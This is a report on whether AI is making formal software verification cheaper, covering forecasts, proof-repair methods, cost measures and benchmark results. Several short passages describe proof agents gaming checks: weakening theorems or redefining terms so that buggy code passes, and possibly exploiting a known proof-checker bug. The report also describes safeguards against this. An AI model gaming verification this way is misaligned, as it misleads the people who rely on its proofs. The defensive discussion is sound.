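Galois has also published one of the best arguments against expecting too much. Its *Specifications Don't Exist*, which grew out of a talk in late 2024, compares verifying GCC, a widely used C compiler, with verifying a web browser. Verifying GCC would be absurdly expensive, but specialists know how to do it because they have already verified another C compiler, CompCert. Nobody knows how to verify a browser, because nobody has a formal statement of what a browser is supposed to do. Useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple, stable, and agreed on by designers and users. Verification has succeeded for compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, which have such specifications, but Galois considers these a tiny and unrepresentative part of all software.

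Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF format for an American military research programme, but the final specification described neither what PDF readers do nor an agreed view of what they should do. PDF had looked like an easy case because it has a published standard and many implementations. But people blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection, most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad.

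Galois had similar trouble with clients. When it asked for a specification, a client might offer two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. If the system turned out to break a requirement, the client would say that this didn't matter or that the requirement had changed six months earlier. Galois predicts that if proofs become cheap, specialists will "quickly verify every compiler and microkernel, then find that we're stuck". De Moura's experience partly supports this prediction. He told The Peterman Post that he could not fully specify Lean because users keep asking for changes to tools such as its simplifier.

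*Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), an unsigned digest of a lecture a Galois researcher gave that year, lists the effort of proving as "possibly solved" but calls specification the deepest problem. Anyone who wants to trust seL4 without reading its 9,000 lines of C must understand a 5,000-line specification. The digest also records an audience comment that people improve specifications by trying to prove things about them. A theorem that is too easy to prove is probably too weak, and one that is impossible to prove may not match the code. If AI does all the proving, people lose those signals.

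Even cryptographic specifications can be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reports a rounding error in the verified library libcrux's specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. The firm is in open dispute with libcrux's developers.

Other sceptics argue that proofs miss the problems programmers usually face. Kleppmann's post drew more than 400 comments on the technology forum Hacker News, in a thread titled *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025). One commenter listed confusing user interfaces, outside services that change, customers who don't know what they want, and faults that arise between an operating system, a database and a network. An online shop, for example, could prove that its refund rules never pay back more than the customer spent, but the proof would not show that the database had recorded the refund or that the payment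 company had sent the money.

Another commenter pointed out that compilers already do a limited form of verification when they check types. Safe Rust rules out the memory errors in `copy` without a separate proof. Tests add further assurance. In the same discussion, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the key to getting useful results from coding agents is to give them good ways to run and validate their code. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tries to break a stated property with random inputs, and estimates that about a million developers use it. These users get much of the benefit of stating a property without having to prove it. Verification is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than the bugs that remain after types and tests, which is a harder condition to meet than costing less than all the bugs.

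Some doubt that price was ever the main obstacle to using formal methods. Hillel Wayne, in *why dont people use formal methods*, thinks high cost is only part of why so few people use them. A commenter in a forum thread about *What works (and doesn't) selling formal methods* says that people want some expensive things, but almost nobody wants formal methods, partly because a buyer has to agree with the formal model.

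### How the forecasters reply

De Moura accepts that specifications are not always easy to write, but says that developers usually have some properties in mind. He also suggests using a slow, simple program as the specification. For example, a programmer could write a search that looks at every item in turn, and the AI would prove that a faster search always gives the same answer. This works when people agree on the right answer and only need it faster. It does not help with PDF, because the programmer of even a simple reader has to decide how it should handle faulty files.

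A specification can also be partial. Lorica suggests that developers could prove only that a payment system never loses money during a transfer and that nobody pays twice. He would start by using formal methods to look for bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that a few prompts of this kind had produced 16 proposed fixes to the company's toolkit for building agents. Galois also thinks specifications should become more like test cases, which are useful immediately even though they cover very little. Models can help write specifications too. When Google DeepMind verified the messaging service Signal's code in November 2026, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents wrote the proofs without help (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*).

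The verified stack is de Moura's answer to the complaint about interfaces. If developers prove that a database never loses a completed transaction, every program that uses the database can rely on the proof. In the online shop, the proof would cover the refund record, but not the payment company's computers or a confusing checkout page.

The forecasters' best point about testing is that it has no natural end. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, told Latent Space, for *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, that testers can never be sure they have found every problem. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library whose running time depends on the secret key. Its output is correct, so ordinary tests and types would probably miss the leak, but requiring a proof that the code runs in constant time would expose it. His other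 example, Heartbleed, is weaker. This flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL survived two years of code review, but it was an out-of-bounds read, which safe Rust would have stopped without a separate proof.

The table lists the costs each forecaster expects to fall. It omits the sceptics on Hacker News because they made no forecast about the price of proofs.

| Forecaster | Cost expected to fall | When | What stays hard |
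|---|---|---|---|
| Kleppmann, December 2025 | Writing proofs, including the specialist's guidance | "The next few years" | Specifications and programmers' habits |
| Dodds at Galois, 2025 | Proving theorems | "Soon", if the trend continues | Checking that definitions mean what people intended |
| Galois and Math, Inc., *High Voltage* | Verifying 1,200 lines of kernel code, from person-years to days or weeks | During the project | Whatever obstacles the project finds |
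| De Moura, 2026 | Writing and repairing proofs, then testing and certification | Dramatic change in three to five years | Specification and design |
| Galois, *Specifications Don't Exist* | Writing proofs | Perhaps "soon" | Specifications for most software |

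## How does a language model prove something about a program?

A language model proves something about a program by trial and error. It writes a proof and runs the proof checker, which either accepts the proof or returns an error and the goals that remain. The model revises the proof and tries again until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out. Older and newer systems differ mainly in how much of this loop the model controls.

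### From code to goals

Before proving starts, a tool turns the program and its annotations into proof goals, which are logical statements that together imply that the program meets its specification. The three steps of the earlier proof about `copy` are three such goals.

Goals from real code are much harder to read. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Linux kernel loop that reads hexadecimal digits from one buffer and writes bytes into another. One invariant is that the read pointer never falls behind its starting position, which is obvious because each pass moves the pointer forward by two. But the tool that generates the goals also encodes how C treats memory, pointers and integer overflow, so the goal for this invariant fills more than two dozen lines, even when simplified.

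The LemmaNet system has a model read the source code and write helper lemmas that connect the obvious argument to the generated goal. In this case, one lemma stated that moving an address forward within its block of memory keeps it at or after the start, and another that the tool can order two addresses only if they lie in the same block. With these, the proof took a few lines. The model still has to prove the long goal, because nobody has shown that the simpler version describes C correctly.

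### Repairing a proof of `copy`

Suppose a model proposes only `i` ≤ `n` as the invariant for `copy`. In the standard rule for loops, a proof about the body can use the invariant and the loop condition, but nothing else that was true before the loop. The invariant holds at the start and every pass preserves it, so those two goals go through. For the write to `dst[i]`, the checker returns this, with the known facts above the line and the goal below:

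```
i <= n
i < n
---------
i < cap
```

The facts do not imply the goal. If `n` is 100 and `cap` is 64, then `i` = 64 satisfies both facts, but the write would land outside the buffer. The real program never reaches this state, because the early return rules out `n` > `cap`, but the invariant doesn't include that fact. The model adds `n` ≤ `cap`, which completes the invariant from the earlier proof, and the checker accepts the repaired proof. Many automated verifiers keep track of variables that a loop doesn't change and would have supplied this fact automatically.

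Models sometimes respond to a failed proof by changing the wrong invariant. In an example from *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a model gave a loop counter a lower bound but no upper bound. Feedback that was too vague led it to replace a different, correct invariant. The paper proposes showing the model the exact step where its informal argument went wrong. Another option is to give it values that break the invariant, which for `copy` would be `i` = 64, `n` = 100 and `cap` = 64. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) tested repairs with such values and with only a general description of the cause.

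### Missing idea or real bug?

Now change the loop condition from `i < n` to `i <= n`, a common mistake. The loop makes one extra pass, with `i` equal to `n`. Even with `n` ≤ `cap` in the invariant, the goal for the write remains unproved:

```
i <= n
n <= cap
---------
i < cap
```

The facts imply only that `i` ≤ `cap`. If `n` and `cap` are both 64, the function does not return early, the first 64 passes fill the buffer, and the 65th writes to `dst[64]`, one byte past the end. No invariant can make the proof succeed, because it would have to be true at the start of a pass where `i`, `n` and `cap` all equal 64. Adding the invariant `n` < `cap` would prove the goal for the write, but that invariant could not be proved to hold before the first pass. The extra pass also reads `src[n]`, which the specification forbids for every value of `n`.

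In both cases the checker reports that it cannot prove `i < cap`, but one needs a better invariant and the other needs a corrected program.

A gap between "less than" and "at most" does not always indicate a bug. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with the invariant that every array element before position `i` fits in a signed 32-bit integer. The goal was to prove the same for any position `i1` up to and including `i`. The agent applied the invariant directly, and Rocq returned the goal `i1` < `i`, but the assumptions gave only `i1` ≤ `i`. The agent then split the proof into two cases. If `i1` < `i`, the invariant applies. If `i1` = `i`, the assumptions already included a separate fact about element `i`, stated using a defined term, `is_sint32`. The agent looked up the definition, expanded it and finished the proof. An older agent, AutoRocq, made the same split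 and looked up the same definition but did not expand it, and it used up its token budget on a goal that was true.

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, list four possible causes of a failure: the statement is false, the invariant is too weak, the proof lacks a fact, or the verifier has too many facts to consider at once. To tell the first two apart, their agent runs a Python version of the program on random inputs. On `copy`, the tests would work like this:

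- A truth test checks a claim in states that the program actually reaches. With the faulty loop, any run in which `n` equals `cap` reaches `i` = `cap`, so `i` < `cap` is false there and no proof exists.
- An induction test takes a state from a real run, changes some values while keeping the invariant true, and executes one pass. With the correct loop and the weak invariant, it could set `i` to 64, `n` to 100 and `cap` to 64. The next write misses the buffer, although no real run does this, so the invariant is too weak.

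These tests can find counterexamples but cannot prove anything, and random inputs might never make `n` equal to `cap`. Still, when Wesselink and colleagues tried them on seven goals that all their other techniques had failed to resolve, all seven were false. The overloaded verifier needs a different fix. For one graph algorithm, the main method still had 36 timeouts until the agent hid every definition the solver did not need, which cut the solver's work by 93%.

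Sometimes the mistake is in the statement itself. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will reject any attempted proof of it.

### Searching, splitting and stopping

Between attempts, the agent built by Afonso and colleagues can look at the goals at any earlier point in its proof, search the library for useful lemmas, and replace everything after a chosen line. It proved 120 of 200 lemmas, but only 81 when the researchers made it start over after every error instead of keeping the good part of a failed proof. The agent had up to 30 minutes and 200,000 tokens for each lemma, not counting text it had already processed, and could give up early. Nobody had written proofs for many of these lemmas, so some may be impossible to prove.

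Longer proofs have to be split up. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code did this for CertiRocq. The developer first asked the agent to finish an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines, but the agent stalled, repeatedly trying similar fixes. The developer then had it start from scratch and follow the structure of an existing proof about a related part of the compiler. The agent stated the theorems, sketched each case, left placeholders for what it could not yet prove, and stated helper lemmas as it needed them. The developer told it to fill the placeholders inside each case before proving the helper lemmas, which worked well.

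### Three generations of method

The earliest provers based on machine learning predicted one proof step at a time. To train them, researchers replay human-written proofs and record the goal before every step, so a five-step proof yields five training examples. Given the goal `i < cap` and the facts needed to prove it, such a model might suggest the command that solves simple inequalities. This method needs many human proofs to learn from. It also needs a person or a program to choose among the suggestions, because one bad step can make the rest of the proof impossible.

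Tree search automates that choice. Each node of the tree is a partial proof, and each branch is a possible next step. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built a system of this kind for seL4. In each round it works as follows:

1. It picks up to five promising partial proofs and asks a small model for 128 possible next steps for each.
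2. Isabelle tries every step. If Isabelle rejects one, the system tries variants, such as replacing a lemma name that doesn't exist with a similar one that does.
3. Automatic tools discard any partial proof whose goals duplicate another's or have a counterexample.
4. The system ranks what is left by the average of log *p* over the steps so far, where *p* is the probability that the model gave each step.

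Averaging the log probabilities of an attempt's steps stops the search from always preferring short attempts. An attempt with three steps of probability 0.5 each has a total log probability of −2.08, which is lower than the −1.20 of an attempt with a single step of probability 0.3. Its average is −0.69, so averaging ranks the longer attempt higher.

A counterexample at step 3 usually means that a bad proof step has turned a true goal into a false one. Dropping the fact `n` ≤ `cap` from the proof of `copy` would do this. For one seL4 theorem about adding machine numbers, the model generated 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates and about half of the rest to false goals, leaving about 2,250 to consider. If the search fails, the system passes its best partial proofs to Sledgehammer, a tool that calls several automatic solvers. People have to supply the theorem, the training proofs and all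 the search rules.

Automated verifiers have a simpler equivalent. Dafny's website describes dafny-annotator, which asks a model for five annotations, tries each one at every possible place in the program, and keeps the first that Dafny can prove. It does this up to five times. The tool is meant for correct programs that lack only annotations, so on the faulty `copy` it would look for an invariant that doesn't exist.

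The newest method has a general-purpose coding agent prove whole lemmas. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Code only the name of a lemma. The agent read the source file and wrote a complete proof. If Rocq rejected it, a surrounding program returned the failing line, the error message and the open goal, and the agent tried again, up to 30 times in the same conversation. The agent chose which lemmas to look up and when to abandon an approach, and it often adapted the proof of a similar lemma nearby. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Rocq framework for verifying programs with several threads, most on the first attempt.

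Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs but kept the definitions and lemma statements that Iris's developers had refined for over a decade, so the agent did not have to work out how to divide up the problem. Wesselink and colleagues' agent started from published descriptions of 37 algorithms and wrote the specifications, the code, the invariants and 2,351 lemmas itself. People approved each specification before the proving began and suggested a new approach when the agent stopped making progress.

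### What a wrong proof costs

Most of the steps a tree search tries are wrong, and even good agents often need several attempts. These failures are acceptable because a rejected proof uses only computing time. No person has to read it, and none of it remains in the finished work. Kan and colleagues ran their agent on Iris for about 16 days without anyone intervening, though they had to limit each proof step to 300 seconds because some commands run forever without producing an error.

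An agent may also weaken the theorem, as the CertiRocq developer warned, and rereading the theorem will not always reveal the change. The agent could make the faulty `copy` pass by redefining a region of `k` bytes to contain `k` + 1 bytes, without changing the text of the specification. Wesselink and colleagues therefore lock the specification and every definition it depends on. Kan and colleagues block placeholders and new axioms (statements that the checker accepts without proof), and check that the agent has not dropped or altered the lemma.

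Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statements in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly those statements, using the same definitions and only approved axioms.

These precautions do not ensure that the statement matches what its author meant, or that the formal model is accurate. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an overflow in the code Lean uses to reserve memory. That code added 24 bytes to the size a program asked for. If the program asked for 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum wrapped around and Lean reserved only 23 bytes. A proof that every write stays below `cap` does not prevent writes past the end of a buffer that is smaller than `cap`.

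*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the checker flaw that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. The flaw came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers, and Lean had accepted the disproof. An independent checker called nanoda had accepted it too, because it also exploited an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda. That bug was already public and had been fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the bug report. De Moura still recommends using a second checker, since fooling both took two separate bugs, but he warns users to keep both up to date.

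## What should be measured to tell whether verification has become cheaper?

People paying for verification need to know the total cost of getting a stated guarantee for a program and keeping that guarantee as the program changes. Most studies of AI provers instead report how many lemmas an agent proved or what each proof cost. Those measures can improve a great deal while the total cost barely falls.

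### Success rate on stated lemmas

The share of lemmas an agent proves depends heavily on how people divided up the work beforehand. Kan and colleagues ran their agent on two versions of the same part of Iris, and it eventually proved everything in both. The Rocq version has 49 lemmas, of which the agent proved 75.5% on the first attempt, at 149 seconds per lemma. The Lean version states the same algebra as 72 smaller lemmas, of which the agent proved 90.3% on the first attempt, at 97 seconds per lemma. The time per lemma was about a third lower for the Lean version, but the total time was only slightly lower, at about 1.9 hours compared with 2.0.

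Success rates also drop when proofs depend on one another across a large codebase. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex on several sets of Lean problems. It solved 91.9% of CLEVER, a set of short, separate programs, but only one of the 43 tasks in Vero, which come from whole code repositories. Their system, CoCo-Prover, decides for each goal whether to use free automation or pay for a model's reasoning. Using the same model as Codex, it solved all of CLEVER and 23 of the Vero tasks.

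Two systems with equal success rates can differ widely in cost. CoCo-Prover solved all 189 problems in a third set, VERINA, with either of two models, but doing so cost $245 with GPT-5.6-Terra and $80 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A pass rate also doesn't show why an agent failed, so Galois wants benchmarks to record where the agent's reasoning went wrong.

### Money or tokens per proved lemma

Token counts are a poor measure of cost because providers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, the agents that verified the xv6 kernel read 174.3 billion tokens, but 171.8 billion of these came from a cache of text the model had already processed, and cached tokens are much cheaper. The xv6 researchers paid less than $3,000 for subscriptions, and Kan and colleagues also used a flat subscription, so neither project's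 spending shows what a company would pay at per-token prices.

The mean cost per goal can overstate what a typical goal costs, while the median can understate a project's total cost. On goals from real-world C programs, Zhao and colleagues' proof agent cost a median of $0.37 per goal but a mean of $1.03, because a few goals were very expensive. At that mean, 1,000 such goals would cost about $1,030.

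Failures also distort the price. An agent that gives up early, or cheats by weakening the theorem, spends little on the problems where an honest proof is expensive. Yao and colleagues therefore compare costs only on problems that both systems solved, which is fairer but ignores the hard problems. On the one Vero task that both Codex and CoCo-Prover solved with GPT-5.6-Terra, Codex cost $1.60 and CoCo-Prover cost $3.60, but CoCo-Prover solved 22 tasks that Codex did not.

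Extrapolating from a price per lemma is also risky. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model use. It multiplies the number of goals by $12.60, one agent's average cost per problem across several benchmarks. That agent solved only 54% of the problems in one well-known mathematics benchmark, and the estimate leaves out the cost of having people prove the goals the agent would fail on.

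### What the leftover lemmas cost

An example with invented figures shows how much this omission matters. A project has 1,000 lemmas, and an expert who charges $100 an hour needs four hours to prove each one, so proving them all by hand costs $400,000. An agent tries each lemma once, at $0.50 an attempt, and proves 600 of them for $500. That is $0.83 per proved lemma, about 1/480 of the expert's $400. The expert then proves the other 400 for $160,000, so the total cost falls by a factor of about 2.5, to $160,500.

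Agents often fail on the same lemmas again, so repeated attempts help less than they would if failures were random. With random failures, only about ten lemmas would remain after five rounds, at a total cost of about $5,000. Yao and colleagues allowed up to $30 per problem, but Codex solved relatively few more problems after the first $5.

The leftover lemmas are probably also harder than average. Suppose they take the expert seven hours each, and the other 600 would take two. Proving everything by hand still costs $400,000, but the cost with the agent rises to $280,500, and the saving shrinks to a factor of 1.4.

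Proving is only part of a project, so the saving on the whole is smaller still. If proving is a fraction f of the total cost and becomes s times cheaper, its share shrinks from f to f/s, while the remaining 1 − f stays the same. The total cost therefore falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If f is 0.8, making proofs ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by a factor of 3.6, and making them a hundred times cheaper cuts it by a factor of 4.8. The reduction could be at most a factor of 5, even if proofs were free. If lemmas made up 80% of the cost of the illustrative project, the factor of 2.5 would fall to 1.9.

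The value of f varies a lot between projects. For seL4, proving took 11 of the 20 person-years, so f was 0.55, and the total would have fallen by at most a factor of 2.2 if proving had taken no time. A later kernel that reused the team's tools would have a higher f. For Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area, the original team spent 233.5 hours writing the specification and arguing informally that it was right. *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (2020) estimates that encoding the specification in an automated tool and proving all 523 goals took another 40 to 120 hours. That was 15% to 34% of the combined time, so eliminating this work would have cut the total by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5.

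The formula also assumes that the other costs do not change, but if cheap proofs lead people to verify more properties, they will have more specifications to write and review.

### Lines of proof

Before AI, the length of a proof was a reasonable guide to the effort behind it. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) reports that part of CompCert took about 37,000 lines of Rocq and two person-years, or 18,500 lines per person-year. The rate for the main seL4 proofs was about 15,000 lines per person-year. At those rates, the 1.27 million lines that AI agents wrote for xv6 would have taken 70 to 85 person-years, but the project took 102 days.

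Proof length now depends partly on how agents write. The xv6 researchers had their agents spell out many steps instead of calling commands that search for them, because Rocq checks such proofs faster. When an agent later translated the whole development into Lean, the proof was about half as long. Length also varies widely with the property being proved. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports a median of 104 lines for 1,054 machine-written proof files about Rust programs. The longest has 1,167 lines and compares two runs of a 55-line program across six loop components. For xv6, agents wrote about 190 lines of Rocq for each line of the kernel, although about a fifth of the Rocq concerns user programs.

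Long proofs also take longer to check. Checking and building the xv6 development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, which slows down every agent waiting for a result.

### Human hours per verified line

Human hours are the measure closest to what the forecasts predict, but few studies record them. The xv6 researchers reported writing 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words and a total of 160,091 words. Typing that much takes about 70 hours, but most of their work was presumably thinking, reading and designing. If both had worked on nothing else for all 102 days, they would have verified about 33 lines per person-day, compared with fewer than four for the seL4 proof.

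The price of an hour's work depends on who can do it. Both xv6 researchers had helped to verify file systems before, and they had to design the main abstractions themselves. Reviewing also takes time. Late in the project, they asked an agent whether all the remaining work was done. It replied that one theorem, about surviving a crash, was vacuous because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot. An agent had already noted this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. Counting only the hours spent proving would leave out the time needed to find such problems.

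### Size of the trusted base

A smaller trusted base gives people less to read and fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed. The main xv6 theorem describes what may appear on the console when someone types certain commands. Its statement depends on 630 definitions (4,627 lines) and on another 21,212 lines that describe the RISC-V processor. The million or more lines of proof do not add to the trusted base.

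But a short list of definitions can hide large assumptions. A proof about C source code doesn't require a model of the processor, so its definitions may be much shorter, but its users must trust the compiler and the hardware. Short definitions can also be wrong. The xv6 researchers found 35 discrepancies when they compared their machine model with an emulator and two other RISC-V implementations. In one, the model's disk always handled requests in order, while the emulator's could reorder them. A study should therefore report its assumptions and how they were tested, as well as line counts.

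### Upkeep per code change

The work needed to keep a proof up to date determines whether verification suits software that changes often. In the interview study *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), practitioners found this upkeep so painful that they advised verifying only "frozen" code. The computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that the problem would doom verification altogether, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recounts.

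The researchers updated the xv6 proof for new versions of the kernel 26 times. For the 25 updates they could measure, the median was 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Most of the changes were mechanical, because recompiling the kernel moves its addresses. The longest update took 12.2 hours, partly because the new source code contained an extra check and the specification had to change. The seL4 change that took a person-year was of a different kind, so comparing it with these updates does not show how much less work upkeep now takes.

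Counting broken proofs doesn't show how much it costs to maintain them. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests whether Lean proofs still work after someone rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. Many of the broken proofs could be fixed by changing one name, so the paper warns against reading its results as maintenance costs.

*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) measured repair more directly in a small experiment with twelve updates to Python components. Each update was tried twice with the old proofs available and twice without them. Models completed the new proofs in 14 of 24 trials when they could reuse the old ones, using 34 responses, and in 10 of 24 when they started again, using 46. According to the paper, this does not establish a general advantage for reuse. The cost of verification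 should still include failures, since a person would have had to finish at least ten of the 24 trials under either approach.

### Share of deployed code

Many forecasts are about widespread verification, which suggests measuring the share of software in use that has a proof. That share is low now. For example, companies run their databases on libraries such as etcd that implement Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. None of the production Raft libraries listed in *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) has a published machine-checked proof of its code.

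This share could stay low even if proofs cost almost nothing, for instance if nobody wrote the specifications. It could also jump without any fall in cost if one verified library were installed on millions of devices. It measures adoption, and is weak evidence about cost unless a study also reports which properties the proofs cover.

### Why the guarantee must stay the same

A study can make verification look cheaper by proving less, such as memory safety instead of functional correctness. Replacing a proof with a weaker kind of check can lower the cost much further, as two recent AI systems illustrate.

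*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that looks for bugs in large programs without human-written specifications. A language model starts with the program's entry points and writes an English description of what each function should do, based largely on how other functions use it. The model then reasons through the function's code and reports a possible bug if the code's result does not match the description. It writes and runs up to ten tests to trigger the bug, and drops the report if none succeeds.

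Describing a function from its callers' point of view helps when the code is wrong. Anthropic's AI-written C compiler had a function that rejected some words by their first letter before looking up the rest in a list of C keywords, and it wrongly rejected `nullptr`. The system found the mistake when the function's description was based on its callers, but a description based on the code alone repeated it.

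Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four AI-written systems totalling 277,000 lines. The run took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, for which they give no price, and found 522 new bugs. They say FM-Agent "cannot ensure soundness", which means that it may approve faulty code. The tests filter out false alarms, but nothing catches a function that the model wrongly approves. In a trial on short functions, the model predicted the output correctly in 438 of 444 cases. The same error rate across the four systems' 8,549 functions would mean about 115 wrong judgements, though predicting an output is a different task from judging a function. FM-Agent also handles only sequential code, while xv6 runs on several processor cores at once.

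*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BMC-Agent, which leaves more of the judgement to a solver. A model proposes a contract for each function, stating what its callers must provide and what the function guarantees. A bounded model checker then searches for any input that satisfies the contract but breaks a safety rule, following each loop for a limited number of passes. In one example, a function reads four bytes through a pointer, and the model first requires only that the pointer is not null. The checker finds a counterexample, a pointer to fewer than four readable bytes, but no caller in the program passes one. The model therefore tightens the contract to require four readable bytes, and the checker accepts the function.

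This check is stronger than a model's opinion because the solver considers every input within the limits, but it is weaker than the proof of `copy`. If a version of `copy` accepted up to 100 bytes but always wrote to a 64-byte buffer, it would overflow on the 65th pass, and a checker that stopped after 64 passes would miss it. The contract is also inferred from the existing code, so a new caller could break it.

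BMC-Agent analysed 600 functions from VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI, in 14.1 hours. Sun and colleagues estimate the cost at $89.71, or about $0.15 per function, by extrapolating from the 42.8% of model calls for which they had usage data. The $0.15 is the cost per function analysed, whether or not the checker cleared it. The system is useful for finding bugs. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 fixes based on its findings, and the researchers had confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects.

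Sun and colleagues also ran FM-Agent on VibeOS and reviewed both systems' reports by hand. Of FM-Agent's 120 reports, 20 were real bugs, compared with 21 of BMC-Agent's 43. Both systems found confirmed bugs in only four of the same functions, so each missed most of the faulty functions the other found. This is partly because they look for different things. For example, FM-Agent caught a sound driver that reported success after a failure, a type of bug BMC-Agent did not find in VibeOS.

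| | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent | Machine-checked proof of xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides | A language model, with tests to confirm bugs | A solver | A proof checker |
| Standard for the code | English descriptions by a model | Contracts inferred by a model, plus chosen safety checks | A formal theorem that people chose |
| Runs covered | No guarantee | All inputs the contract allows, up to a set number of loop passes | Every run the machine model allows |
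| Scale | 277,000 lines in 2 days | 600 functions in 14.1 hours | 6,657 lines in 102 days |
| Reported cost | 3.4 billion tokens | About $90 | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus cloud computers and two researchers' time |

FM-Agent is about 2,000 times faster than the xv6 project in lines per day. This figure does not measure the cost of a proof, because FM-Agent does not produce proofs.

### What a study should report

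To show that verification has become cheaper, a study should report:

- the exact theorem, the code it covers, and everything the proof assumes
- how many goals the agent attempted, how many it failed to prove, and what it cost people to finish them
- the cost of all model use at public prices, including failed attempts
- human hours for specifying, guiding, proving and reviewing, and how experienced the people were
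- the cost of later code changes, with a description of each kind of change
- the cost of getting the same guarantee for the same or very similar code without the new method

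## How often do models complete proofs from existing verified projects?

Researchers usually test a model by deleting a theorem's proof from a verified project, keeping the theorem's statement and everything it depends on, and asking the model to write a new proof. A proof checker then accepts or rejects it. In 2024 GPT-4 proved about a fifth of a sample of theorems from seL4. By July 2026 a code agent had proved every lemma that researchers gave it from several Rocq libraries, including some very hard ones about concurrent programs. These scores measure how well models prove statements that people have already worked out, not the share of work the models save.

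### Early results: seL4 and FSCQ

*Selene* (Zhang, Lu and Duan, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 340 seL4 lemmas. The prompt included each lemma's statement and five sample proofs. GPT-4 proved about 20% of the lemmas with one try per lemma and 27.06% with five. Later papers cite both numbers as *Selene*'s result.

The score depended almost entirely on the length of the human proof. On its first try, GPT-4 proved 42% of the 139 lemmas with one-line proofs, 8% of the 104 with proofs of two to six lines, and none of the 59 with proofs of seven to twenty lines. The other 38 human proofs were in a different style, and GPT-4 proved four of those lemmas. The researchers had excluded proofs longer than twenty lines. More than half of the failures came from faulty reasoning, and most of the rest from citing lemmas or commands that don't exist. Showing GPT-4 the error message and letting it try again raised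 its score on one-line proofs from 42% to 53%, but simply asking it to try again raised the score to 50%.

*Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on FSCQ, a file system with a Rocq proof that it keeps data intact after a crash. Using a simple tree search, models of that period, such as GPT-4o, proved 38% of a sample of its theorems. They proved over 57% of the theorems whose human proofs were short. Such theorems make up about 60% of FSCQ, so if the sample had the same mix, the models proved only about one in ten of the rest. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced the ones they tested.

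### Small models trained on seL4

AutoReal is a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained it on about 200,000 steps from seL4 proofs, each with a written explanation, and kept the test theorems out of the training data. AutoReal writes a whole proof at once, without seeing Isabelle's response to each step. It was tested on all 660 theorems in ten files, one from each part of the seL4 proofs. It proved 51.67% of them, but only 13 of the 46 in the file that connects the C code to the design. It also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems in three security projects on a quantum-resistant encryption scheme, RSA signatures and elliptic curves.

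The paper compares the seL4 score with Selene's 27.06%, though it acknowledges that the two tests are hard to compare. One difference is that GPT-4 had five tries and AutoReal had up to 256. With five tries, AutoReal proved 37.12%, so more than half of the gap comes from the extra attempts.

AutoReal also received the definitions and lemmas used in each theorem's human proof. On a subset of 105 theorems, it proved 57 with this list and 24 without it. In a new project the list would not exist, and an expert would have to guess it. AutoReal's 341 successful seL4 proofs were also short, with 670 steps in total, or about two each.

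He and colleagues ran a larger test on seL4 with the tree search described earlier. They trained small models on about 26,000 of 29,125 theorems and tested them on the rest. They report that their best system proved 77.6% of the test theorems, and just under 70% of those from three parts of the project that were missing from the training data. Sledgehammer, which uses no language model, proved 40.3% alone, so older automation could probably have proved about half of the theorems that the best system did.

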